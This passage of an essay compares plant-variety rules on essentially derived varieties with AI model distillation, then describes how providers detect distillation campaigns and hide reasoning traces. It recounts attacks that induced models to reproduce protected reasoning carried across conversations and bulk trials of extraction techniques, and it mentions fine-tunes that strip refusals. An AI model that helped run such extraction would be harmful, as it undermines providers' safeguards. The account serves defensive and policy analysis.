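In the first case, Danziger sued Biological Industries over a variety called Bambino. Danziger's AFLP test gave a Jaccard similarity of 0.91, meaning that Bambino and Million Stars shared 91% of the markers found in either. Biological Industries later produced a test showing a genetic difference of more than 13%, and pointed to at least nine clear differences in form. In September 2007 a judge at the District Court of The Hague, ruling on provisional measures, sided with Danziger. IE-Forum's *Danziger Dan Flower Farm vs. Biological Industries Plant Propagation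 Ltd. c.s* (2007) notes that Bambino was much closer to Million Stars than other, non-mutated gypsophilas were.

According to Overdijk, the judge also relied on an expert's opinion that radiation could change about 3.5% of the markers, or 8 out of 228. That figure makes the ruling harder to follow, since a similarity of 0.91 leaves 9% of the markers unshared. The judge found some support in the lower thresholds that breeders of other crops used. Overdijk also reports that the judge did not believe the company when it denied using Danziger's plant. The judge dismissed the visible differences as irrelevant or insignificant.

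In Danziger v. Astée, the Court of Appeal in The Hague gave appearance much more weight. Danziger claimed that Astée Flowers' variety Blancanieves was derived from Dangypmini and that the differences came from polyploidization, which multiplies a plant's sets of chromosomes. Danziger's AFLP tests put the genetic similarity of the two varieties at 0.944 and 0.937, while Astée's test put it at 0.822. But in the official comparison, the varieties differed in 17 of the 21 characteristics in UPOV's testing guidelines for the species.

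On 29 December 2009 the court ruled for Astée, holding that an EDV may differ from its initial variety in only "one or a few" inheritable characteristics. Nine of the 17 differences concerned the structure of the plant and the form of its flowers, which affect the value of a cut flower, and those nine alone exceeded the limit.

The court did not trust the DNA evidence either. AFLP generally records only whether a DNA fragment is present or absent, and the parties had used between 230 and 260 markers. The court wanted markers that can take many forms and a reliable sample from the whole genome. This caution seems reasonable, because with a threshold of 0.90, for example, the gap between 0.944 and 0.822 would have meant that the choice of laboratory decided the case.

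UPOV's 2023 notes remove most of the support for a test based on counting differences. If Danziger brought the same case today and could prove that Blancanieves was a polyploid form of Dangypmini, UPOV would regard it as predominantly derived. The 17 differences would not by themselves be too many. Danziger would still have to prove where the plant came from, with better DNA evidence than it had in 2009. It might also lose because of the nine important differences if the court required an EDV to retain every essential characteristic.

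### The seedless mandarin

The English High Court imposed that requirement in Nador Cott v. Asda, the first British ruling on essential derivation. The case suited the question well because both sides agreed on where the new variety came from and how it differed from the old one.

In the early 1980s Dr El Bachir Nadori, a researcher in Morocco, identified a promising mandarin tree. Farmers tried it but removed the trees in 1985 because the fruit had too many seeds. Three years later Nadori noticed that fruit from out-of-season flowers had no seeds. He covered some trees with insect nets before they flowered, and their fruit was seedless too. The variety, now called Nadorcott, cannot fertilise itself, so its fruit has no seeds unless bees bring pollen from a compatible variety. Growers in South Africa have found up to 24 seeds in a single cross-pollinated fruit.

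In 1985 Nadori had also sent budwood (cuttings for grafting) to the University of California, Riverside. Researchers there irradiated budwood descended from his to make the plants sterile, and produced a variety called Tang Gold. Its fruit is practically seedless whatever grows nearby, and its pollen is practically sterile. The two sides agreed that these were the only differences between the varieties, and that the irradiation had caused both.

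Nador Cott Protection (NCP), which owns the rights in Nadorcott, sued Asda for selling Tang Gold fruit. NCP argued that the derivation and conformity conditions should be read together, so that an EDV must keep the essential characteristics of the initial variety except where the act of derivation changed them. If an EDV had to keep them all, NCP argued, the exception would have no purpose. NCP also relied on paragraph 19 of UPOV's notes and on the EU's version of the rule, which leaves out the words about retaining essential characteristics.

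Asda replied that this reading would make the rest of the definition meaningless. Nearly every difference in a mutant results from the act of derivation, so if a court ignored those differences, every mutant would be an EDV and there would be no reason for the law to mention essential characteristics. Asda proposed that a plant with a new characteristic would usually still be an EDV, while a plant in which an existing essential characteristic had changed would not.

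Mr Justice Mellor gave judgment for Asda on 12 March 2026. He found that the notes did not help to decide how to balance encouraging new varieties against preventing plagiarism, so he gave "retaining" and "conforms" their ordinary meanings and applied them as separate requirements. An EDV therefore had to keep the essential characteristics of its initial variety, with no exception for those changed by the act of derivation.

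He did use the notes to decide which characteristics were essential. Consumers want mandarins with few or no seeds and do not care how growers achieve this, but the method matters a great deal to growers. Nadorcott growers must net their trees or plant them well away from compatible varieties, perhaps two or three kilometres, and may need to keep their pollen from spoiling a neighbour's crop. Tang Gold growers do not need these precautions. Mellor concluded that seediness and viable pollen were essential characteristics of Nadorcott, and that Tang Gold had retained neither.

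That ended the claim, although Tang Gold met the other conditions. It was predominantly derived from Nadorcott, was clearly distinguishable from it, and conformed to it apart from the two differences caused by the irradiation. Mellor also considered whether NCP should have acted against the growers first, but did not need this issue to dismiss the claim.

The ruling contradicts the breeders' view of the 2023 notes more than it contradicts paragraph 19. Mellor excused two differences in essential characteristics, so he agreed that the conformity condition can excuse them. He disagreed with NCP about the requirement to retain those characteristics, which UPOV does little more than restate in the notes. Spain had made much the same point in 2021.

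Mellor explained that his two requirements are compatible because derivation may add essential characteristics to those of the initial variety. The exception then has little effect, since a plant that keeps every essential characteristic and gains another already conforms to its source. Both sides' readings therefore make some of the words redundant. The Patents Court judgment quotes a possible explanation from Bart Kiewiet, who in 2002, as president of the EU's plant variety office, called the wording the result of a "not entirely successful attempt to simplify" an earlier draft.

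The line between adding a characteristic and changing one is also unclear. Making a wheat resistant to rust could be described as adding resistance or as removing susceptibility. Tang Gold could be described as Nadorcott with added sterility. UPOV wrote in 2017 that disease resistance might be an essential characteristic where a variety is susceptible to disease. This supports treating even a weakness such as seediness as essential, but UPOV dropped the remark from the 2023 notes.

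Under the ruling, a competitor who makes a worthless change needs permission to sell the result, but one who fixes a serious fault may not need it. That is sensible if the aim is only to stop copies like the spotted apple. Seedlessness without nets is a real improvement, and if NCP had won, it could have refused permission to sell Tang Gold or charged a high price for it. On the other hand, the university got the taste, size and easily peeled skin from Nadorcott, and NCP receives nothing for them. A Riverside professor who worked on Tang Gold compared it to the previous year's car with better fuel economy.

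The case may be of limited use as a guide to others because of how the parties argued it. NCP never specified which of Nadorcott's characteristics it considered essential, and its barrister could not argue with much conviction that seediness was inessential. The parties also agreed not to cross-examine the expert witnesses. Another breeder might present better evidence that buyers value a variety for qualities the derived plant kept.

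The result could also differ in another country. The EU's regulation requires a variety to conform "essentially" to the initial variety except for differences caused by derivation, and does not separately require retention, so NCP would have a stronger case there. Mellor acknowledged that an EU court might reach a different result. Australia's law is narrower than Britain's because a variety is not an EDV if any important, non-cosmetic feature distinguishes it from the original. Tang Gold would probably not be an EDV under that rule, because producing seedless fruit without nets is more than a cosmetic difference.

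NCP obtained permission to appeal on 15 April 2026, according to *Sowing the Seeds*, by Edwards, Conlan and colleagues, and the appeal appears to be still pending. In Fruitnet's *Group to fight on after court ruled Asda had not infringed*, the company argues that the judge's "narrow interpretation" discourages investment in new plants. Asda is separately trying to invalidate the British right in Nadorcott. If Asda succeeds, NCP will have no British right to enforce against Tang Gold, even if the Court of Appeal decides that the variety is essentially derived.

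## Applying the derivation test to distilled models

In Nador Cott v. Asda, both sides agreed that Tang Gold came from Nadorcott and argued about how much of Nadorcott it had kept. In a dispute over a distilled model, the parties would probably argue about origin instead. The student might plainly have the teacher's most valuable abilities, but its developer could argue that it does not come from the teacher in any sense that plant law recognises.

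UPOV wrote the EDV test for plants, and it has no legal force for AI models. This section's mapping onto models, verdicts on the six cases and performance test are therefore analysis by analogy. The plant rules, experiments, and definitions in licences and laws come from the sources cited with them.

### Matching each condition to a model

UPOV explains that predominant derivation in plants "concerns the genetic source". A model's parameters are its closest equivalent to a genome, and a developer who adjusts them slightly keeps most of what the original learned. A fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the parameters) therefore descends from the original much as a mutant plant descends from its single parent.

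Developers also merge models by averaging their parameters. If each of two models contributes half, the merged model resembles an ordinary cross, and neither is the predominant source. If one contributes 95%, the result is more like a variety after three or four backcrosses. Merging works best when both models are fine-tuned copies of the same base, and the merged model would then usually be an EDV of that base whatever the proportions.

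Distinctness would rarely matter, since almost any retraining changes a model measurably.

The essential characteristics of a model would be the abilities that customers pay for, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, rather than its name or manner of speaking. A distiller may want only one of these abilities, but Mr Justice Mellor's reading in Nador Cott requires an EDV to keep all the essential characteristics of its source. A student that copied only the teacher's coding ability would therefore not count as derived, even if coding was the main reason customers bought the teacher. A rule for models would have to consider each ability separately, which comes uncomfortably close to letting a provider own a skill.

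The conformity condition fits even less well. It excuses differences that result from the act of derivation, because a breeder starts with the initial variety and changes it. A distiller, by contrast, starts with a different model and makes it more like the teacher. Most of the differences that remain come from the student's base model and existed before distillation.

The central difficulty, however, is the derivation condition:

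1. A variety is essentially derived only if it keeps almost the whole genome of the initial variety.
2. The counterpart of a genome is a model's parameters.
3. A student built on its own base model takes no parameters from the teacher.
4. Such a student is therefore never essentially derived from its teacher, however similar their abilities.

This result is consistent with how plant law treats imitation. A breeder who admires a competitor's compact rose and breeds a similar one from unrelated stock owes the competitor nothing. On a literal reading, distillation is this kind of imitation.

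But the rose breeder still has to spend years making crosses, so her freedom to imitate does little to shorten the competitor's lead. A distiller skips most of the equivalent work. The main purpose of the EDV rule was to stop such shortcuts, and that purpose applies to distillation even though the rule's definition does not cover it.

### Whether training data is a better counterpart of the genome

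The second step of the argument is the easiest to attack. One could say that the training data is the real genome, that the parameters are more like the grown plant, and that the model's architecture corresponds roughly to the soil and weather. A developer who lost the parameters could train a similar model again from the same data. Different models trained on similar data also tend to behave alike even without distillation, as Li, Huang and colleagues note in *Leave It to the Experts* (2025).

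This reply has some force, but a distiller takes the teacher's answers, not its training data. Those answers are part of the teacher's phenotype, and distillation puts them into the student's genotype, which has no parallel in plants.

The teacher's share of the data would also be far too small for predominant derivation, for which even half would not be enough. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's dataset added roughly 4.3 billion tokens, or about 0.02%.

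A defender of the reply could measure the data's effect instead of its volume, since a small set of reasoning traces may change a model more than a trillion tokens of ordinary web text. That seems right to me, but it means no longer using the genome as a standard. The test would become a **contribution rule**, under which a student counts as derived if the teacher's outputs, received directly or through another model, supplied most of an essential ability. It would still require proof that the student learned from the teacher, which a rule against resemblance would not.

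### Six cases

**A light fine-tune of open weights** is the easiest case for the literal test because it has a single parent and so counts as predominantly derived. If the fine-tuning only teaches the model a company's house style, the new model is an EDV. The result is less certain if the fine-tuning removes the model's refusals to answer dangerous questions. If those refusals were an essential characteristic, Mellor's reading could free the new model from the original developer's rights, and whoever fine-tuned it would benefit from making it less safe.

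**A student with a separate base, trained on millions of teacher answers,** falls outside the literal test. If someone else owns the base, the test identifies the wrong owner. DeepSeek's largest student would probably be an EDV of Meta's Llama, and DeepSeek, as the owner of R1, would have no claim to it. The contribution rule would cover this student if the teacher's answers supplied the ability in question. The number of answers would not settle that, because a million answers to questions the base could already handle may add very little.

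Proof that the teacher had some influence on the student would not be enough either. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) could identify the right teacher after a student had trained on only 32 examples, too few for anyone to call the student essentially derived from that teacher.

**A student of several teachers** is harder to test, because UPOV allows an EDV only one initial variety. A student that learned equally from three teachers would have no predominant source, so a distiller could escape the test by dividing its queries among several models. Some developers already mix teachers for ordinary reasons. Rawat and colleagues describe X-Coder, a small coding model whose developers used data from several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The contribution rule could give each provider a claim over the ability it supplied, but a seller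 might then need many permissions, whereas UPOV's rule never requires more than two.

**A student of a student** fits UPOV's rule for chains fairly well, once the contribution rule replaces the genetic test. Suppose laboratory B distils laboratory A's model, and laboratory C distils B's. If C's model still has the essential abilities that came from A, then A has rights in both B's and C's models, and B has none in C's. C may never have had an account with A or known that B distilled A's model. Plant law can also bind a breeder who never handled the initial variety. That breeder can compare DNA with registered varieties before investing, but C has no register of teacher models to check.

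**A model that absorbed teacher text from the public web** is like a variety bred from a pool of stock into which other people had already crossed the protected variety. Convergent breeding is a less close comparison. A common pool can explain the similarity there too, but neither variety descends from the other, whereas some of the teacher's text did reach this model.

The developer of a model trained on a web crawl should usually not be held liable, because any one teacher's text is a small part of the crawl and probably supplied no ability by itself. The developer may not even know it is there. For a similar reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers leave out public synthetic data when they add up the computation behind a model, since they may be unable to distinguish it from other public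 text. The contribution rule could, however, cover a laboratory that deliberately downloads a million of one teacher's reasoning traces, even if the file is public.

**If the teacher was itself distilled**, a distiller could answer a claim by proving that the teacher was essentially derived from a third model, because an EDV cannot be an initial variety. This defence might come up often. Rawat and colleagues call the ancestry of current models "heavily entangled" and suspect that most leading ones may already have learned from each other. When they tested QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most likely teacher. When they tested R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier preview of QwQ both ranked near the top. They treat these results as preliminary, but if both were correct, each family would have learned from the other.

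The defence would also affect providers that had copied nobody. If a provider distilled its commercial model from a larger model of its own, the commercial model could be an EDV of the larger one. The provider would then have no claim against a distiller of the commercial model unless it had also protected the larger model, which it might never have released.

### A test based on performance

The contribution rule needs a way to measure what the teacher's data contributed. One possibility is to compare the student with a version of itself that never had the data:

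$$g = \frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}{T - S_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{with}}$ and $S_{\text{without}}$ are the student's scores with and without the teacher's data, $T$ is the teacher's score, and $g$ is the share of the gap that the data closed.

Suppose a laboratory's model scores 60 on a mathematics test without teacher data and 75 with it, and the teacher scores 80. The data added 15 points to a model that was 20 points behind, so $g$ is 15/20, or 75%. If the laboratory could have reached 74 without the data, $g$ would be 1/6, or about 17%. The finished student scores 75 in both cases, so its similarity to the teacher does not show how much the teacher data improved it.

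A legislature could presume derivation above some value of $g$, perhaps 50%, although the choice would be fairly arbitrary. It would also need to set a minimum gap between the teacher's score and the score the student would have reached without the teacher's data. If the teacher scored 80 and the student would have scored 79 anyway, gaining half a point from the teacher's data would close 50% of the gap.

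The score without the data is hard to obtain because the laboratory may never have trained that version. Researchers can train both versions themselves, as Li and colleagues did by training a small open model on each of nine datasets with and without distillation from DeepSeek-R1, but an outsider has only the finished student. Rawat and colleagues use an earlier model from the same family as a reference, which works well for identifying a teacher. The earlier model would be a poor substitute here because everything else the laboratory improved between the two versions would count as the teacher's contribution.

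Even a cooperative laboratory would have to decide what to use in place of the missing data. In the example it used nothing and scored 60. If it had instead paid mathematicians to write solutions, or used reinforcement learning, it might have reached 70. The teacher's data would then have closed only 5 of the remaining 10 points, or 50%. This second comparison seems fairer to the laboratory, but it depends on a guess about what the laboratory would have done.

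Having several teachers complicates the calculation further. Suppose two teachers each score 80, and the student scores 60 without their data, 73 with data from only one of them and 75 with data from both. Removing one teacher's data lowers the student's score by only two points, so each teacher closed 2 of the 7 points between 73 and 80, or 29%. Together they closed 15 of the 20 points between 60 and 80, or 75%. With a threshold of 50%, neither provider could win alone.

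The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of comparison. Suppose the first student is also tested on general knowledge, scoring 70 without the teacher's data and 71 with it, while the teacher scores 85. On that test $g$ is about 7%. If the two tests count equally, the student's average score is 65 without the data and 73 with it, the teacher's is 82.5, and $g$ is 46%. The provider would want the court to consider only mathematics, and the laboratory would want it to include as many other subjects as possible.

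Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, face a related problem in a study for the European Commission's research centre. They want to know when a modified model has changed enough to count as new, and suggest two ways to measure its behaviour. One gives each model a profile of capability levels and adds up the differences:

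$$d = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

where $C_{o,i}$ and $C_{a,i}$ are the levels of the original and altered models in capability $i$. The other compares their answers question by question, using a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement):

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two independent models that each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time. If the observed agreement is 85%, CAPA is about 0.57. The correction allows for accuracy but not for a shared diet of web text, so models with no teacher-student relationship could still score well above zero.

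Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles, partly because these depend less on the choice of benchmark and partly because general-purpose models are defined by their range. That makes sense for deciding whether a model is new, but it has a serious drawback for distillation. As they point out in their own context, a profile may hardly change when a model improves at only a few specific tasks, and those may be exactly the tasks a distiller wants. Comparing individual answers can detect such narrow changes, but the result then depends heavily on which questions the examiner picks. They leave the threshold for both measures to policymakers.

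### How licences and laws define a derivative model

Some licences already treat a distilled student as a derivative. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover earlier models in its open-weight Gemma family but not Gemma 4, define "Model Derivatives" to include modified copies. The definition also includes any other model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's parameters, operations or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma", and it expressly covers training on synthetic data from Gemma. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* contain almost the same wording.

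This definition is close to the contribution rule because it combines a source with similarity in performance. It is broader in that it sets no minimum contribution and does not limit a student to one teacher. However, it depends on the developer's purpose, so a model accidentally trained on Gemma's text would probably fall outside it.

Google allows derivatives, but anyone who distributes one must pass on Google's restrictions on use, supply a copy of the agreement, and delete the derivative if Google terminates the agreement for a breach. This resembles the first breeder's control over sales of an EDV. The weakness is again that the restrictions depend on contract. Google states that outputs are not derivatives and claims no rights in them. The terms treat use of a derivative as acceptance, but a laboratory that trained on answers posted by a stranger could argue that it never agreed to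 them.

The terms that the data company Databricks publishes for Google's hosted models forbid customers to use outputs "to develop a similar or competing product or service". Google would only have to show that a customer used the outputs for this purpose, not how much they contributed.

New York briefly had a statutory definition of distillation. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes safety and transparency duties on developers of frontier models. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the original act covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and also models trained from them by "knowledge distillation" if that step cost more than $5 million in computing. The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

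That definition also combined source with performance, but it would not have covered a student as large as its teacher, or one that cost less than $5 million to distill. DeepSeek's $10,000 dataset suggests that useful distillation can cost far less than that.

Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and were generally meant to align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The clause would not have helped a provider stop a distiller anyway, because it determined who had safety duties and gave the teacher model's owner no rights.

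The EU's AI Act also concerns duties rather than ownership. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model, with obligations of its own, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training computation, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk (the act's category for the most capable models) and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

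DeepSeek's largest student would be far below the limit. Under the guidelines, training computation is estimated as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The student has as many parameters as the Llama model it started from, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. Three passes over DeepSeek's dataset come to about 13 billion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama. The ratio is less than 0.1%, so under this criterion DeepSeek would not become the provider of a new model. Plant law would probably reach a similar result by treating the student as an EDV of Llama, but EDV status depends on how much the second breeder kept rather than on how much work the modifier did, which is the Commission's criterion.

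R1 counts for little in either calculation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer adding up the computation behind a model with systemic risk includes what was used to generate private synthetic data, even answers it later discards, but not what was used to train the teacher. A student can therefore gain much of a large teacher's ability and stay far below the computation threshold that applies to the teacher.

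## Detecting and obstructing large-scale extraction

Because the law on derived models is so unsettled, providers mostly try to stop distillation while it is happening. They are better placed to do this than plant breeders. A breeder loses track of seed once a customer takes it home, but a provider can log every answer its servers send directly to a distiller.

### What a provider can see

A provider can see when a customer opened an account, which card paid for it, where the customer connects from, how heavily they use the account and what each prompt contains. Little of this is suspicious on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete reasoning, which a consultancy might write for ordinary work. When variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed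 at the same narrow skill, somebody is probably building a training set.

Payments and timing help link accounts that look unrelated. The accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek in February 2026 shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at the same time, apparently to spread the load. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, suggest measures of volume in their joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They advise providers to compare each subscription with its usage, and to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large company.

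Requests for reasoning are a more specific sign. Some prompts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and had it write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced it. Few customers need that, although a tutoring company might.

Request volume per account is of limited use for detecting extraction. At the peak of the largest campaign described in Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), more than 3,500 accounts had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer). That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. But *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign in which OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four each, so a cap on requests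 per account would have done almost nothing against it.

Honest customers can look like distillers. A researcher testing a new model on a benchmark sends thousands of similar prompts in a burst, and a small distiller could easily pass for such a researcher. To look for these patterns, a provider also has to scan what all its customers write, though the great majority have done nothing wrong.

### From an odd account to a named laboratory

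An investigation usually begins with an anomaly, such as a burst of requests for reasoning from a week-old account. Providers find many of these anomalies with classifiers, models trained to separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones. Investigators then look for other accounts that share the first one's payment cards, addresses or prompts, because a distiller rarely relies on one account. Anthropic described a single proxy service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

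Finding the cluster may identify only the proxy service, so the investigator must then work out who is behind the requests. In February, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata (the information that accompanies a request), and in some cases on what other companies had seen. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, the third laboratory it accused, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That switch would be weak evidence by itself, since many ordinary customers also change models on release day.

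Ideally, the provider identifies the organisation behind suspicious traffic before banning the accounts. Anthropic now tries to do this so that it can act against everything the organisation controls. Banning accounts one at a time warns the operator, who can replace them cheaply. Even a large ban may not achieve much. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

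While investigators wait for a firm attribution, the distiller goes on collecting answers. By October, Anthropic was banning some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That leaves little time for attribution unless the investigators already know the network.

A distiller can also spread its requests over several providers and cloud companies, so that each sees only some of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that companies compare their findings. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, made a similar recommendation to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. She favoured shared intelligence and help with monitoring because they also work against other kinds of misuse. She warned that some narrower measures could make American companies less competitive or divert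 resources from other threats.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The September report named seven laboratories and gave totals for five. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the number of days in each period, on the assumption that the campaigns lasted throughout.

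| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

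The other two were MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of running a proxy service through a shell company, and SenseTime, which it accused of buying other people's transcripts.

The increase since February may partly reflect better detection. The totals are also a poor measure of how much the student models learned, because many of the exchanges seem to have served other purposes. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of these for training.

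The attack Google described was much smaller, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that Google blamed "commercially motivated" actors without naming any.

OpenAI noticed the first signs of the July campaign at the start of the month. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the operation down. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, published no technical evidence, citing security.

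The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI covers a longer period and more of the industry. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but scale and sophistication are weak evidence of how much the student models learned.

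The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

The accused companies have made few detailed replies. The Japanese security news article *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど* (三村, 2026) notes that the Chinese side rebutted the advisory. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but his article contains no answer from the company. DeepSeek had responded to an older accusation in 2025, during peer review of its R1 paper. Its researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web text used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated material.

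The accusers supplied all the figures for these campaigns, and none has published an estimate of how many distillers it missed or how many innocent customers it banned.

### Hiding the reasoning

Since some distillers will get through, providers also try to make the outputs these distillers collect less useful, mainly by restricting access to reasoning traces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers extracting these traces one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer let customers read the full trace, and Claude provides a summary instead.

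Anthropic measured the effect of summarising reasoning by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许. The difference of 8.6 points is large, but the share of the student's gain it represents depends on the student's score before distillation, which 许 does not give. If the student started at 60%, summarising removed 42% of what it would have gained. If it started at 70%, summarising removed 83%.

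O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact traces of coding and defensive security work outperformed those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

Hiding a reasoning trace is hard because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation. Providers therefore send the customer's software either an encrypted copy of the trace or a reference to a copy stored on the server. The software sends this back with the next message, and the server restores the reasoning for the model. The customer cannot read the trace, but a distiller may be able to get the model to repeat it, since the model still has access to it.

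In the July campaign against OpenAI, the operators carried protected reasoning from one conversation into another and induced the model to reproduce it there. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of exploiting a similar weakness in Claude. OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators did not break its encryption or enter a database.

Both companies responded by tying the reasoning more closely to the conversation it came from. With Anthropic's newest models, customers who opened programming accounts after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the messages that precede the reasoning. Older Claude models cannot read the traces of newer ones, and traces from Claude Sonnet 5.5 work only for the organisation that made the original request. OpenAI's system discards the reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message. It also scans the instructions a model sends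 to outside software, where pieces of the trace might leak.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

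These are big improvements, but a low average success rate protects a provider less than it may seem to. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then built a larger campaign around the few that worked. A provider has to notice the trial run, or at least block the successful techniques before anyone uses them at scale.

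The remaining 1% to 10% could also be enough for some purposes. That share of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges, while DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on about 800,000 examples. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured the reduction in reasoning tokens rather than in exchanges, and a distiller would throw many of the exchanges away.

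### What the defences cost other customers

Anthropic says its classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 innocent requests. The share of blocked requests that are innocent depends on how common extraction attempts are. Suppose the false-positive rate is exactly 0.1%, the classifier catches 90% of extraction attempts, and 10 million requests arrive. If one request in 100 is an attempt, the classifier blocks 90,000 attempts and about 9,900 innocent requests. If only one in 10,000 is an attempt, it blocks 900 attempts and about 10,000 innocent requests, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are innocent.

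The false-positive rate for individual requests is also a poor guide to how many customers would be wrongly banned. A customer who sends 1,000 innocent requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent, so a provider that banned customers after a single flag would ban many of its heaviest honest users.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards whose false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive, but a legitimate customer can also pay for a request and receive no answer, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out.

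Identity checks are more selective. Anthropic can require them from customers who show signs of reselling Claude or of connecting from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has not published how many honest applicants give up or fail.

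Hiding a model's reasoning affects everyone who uses the model. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, because the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in the trace. A summary may keep some of these signs, but the customer has to trust that it leaves out nothing important.

Blocking distillers also loses the provider money. Anthropic told customers and competitors in October that it had turned away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic from distillers, which it called meaningful revenue. Providers that care less about distillation can collect that revenue instead, and distillers do look for easier targets. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because Zhipu judged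 their safeguards weaker.

### Answers that teach badly

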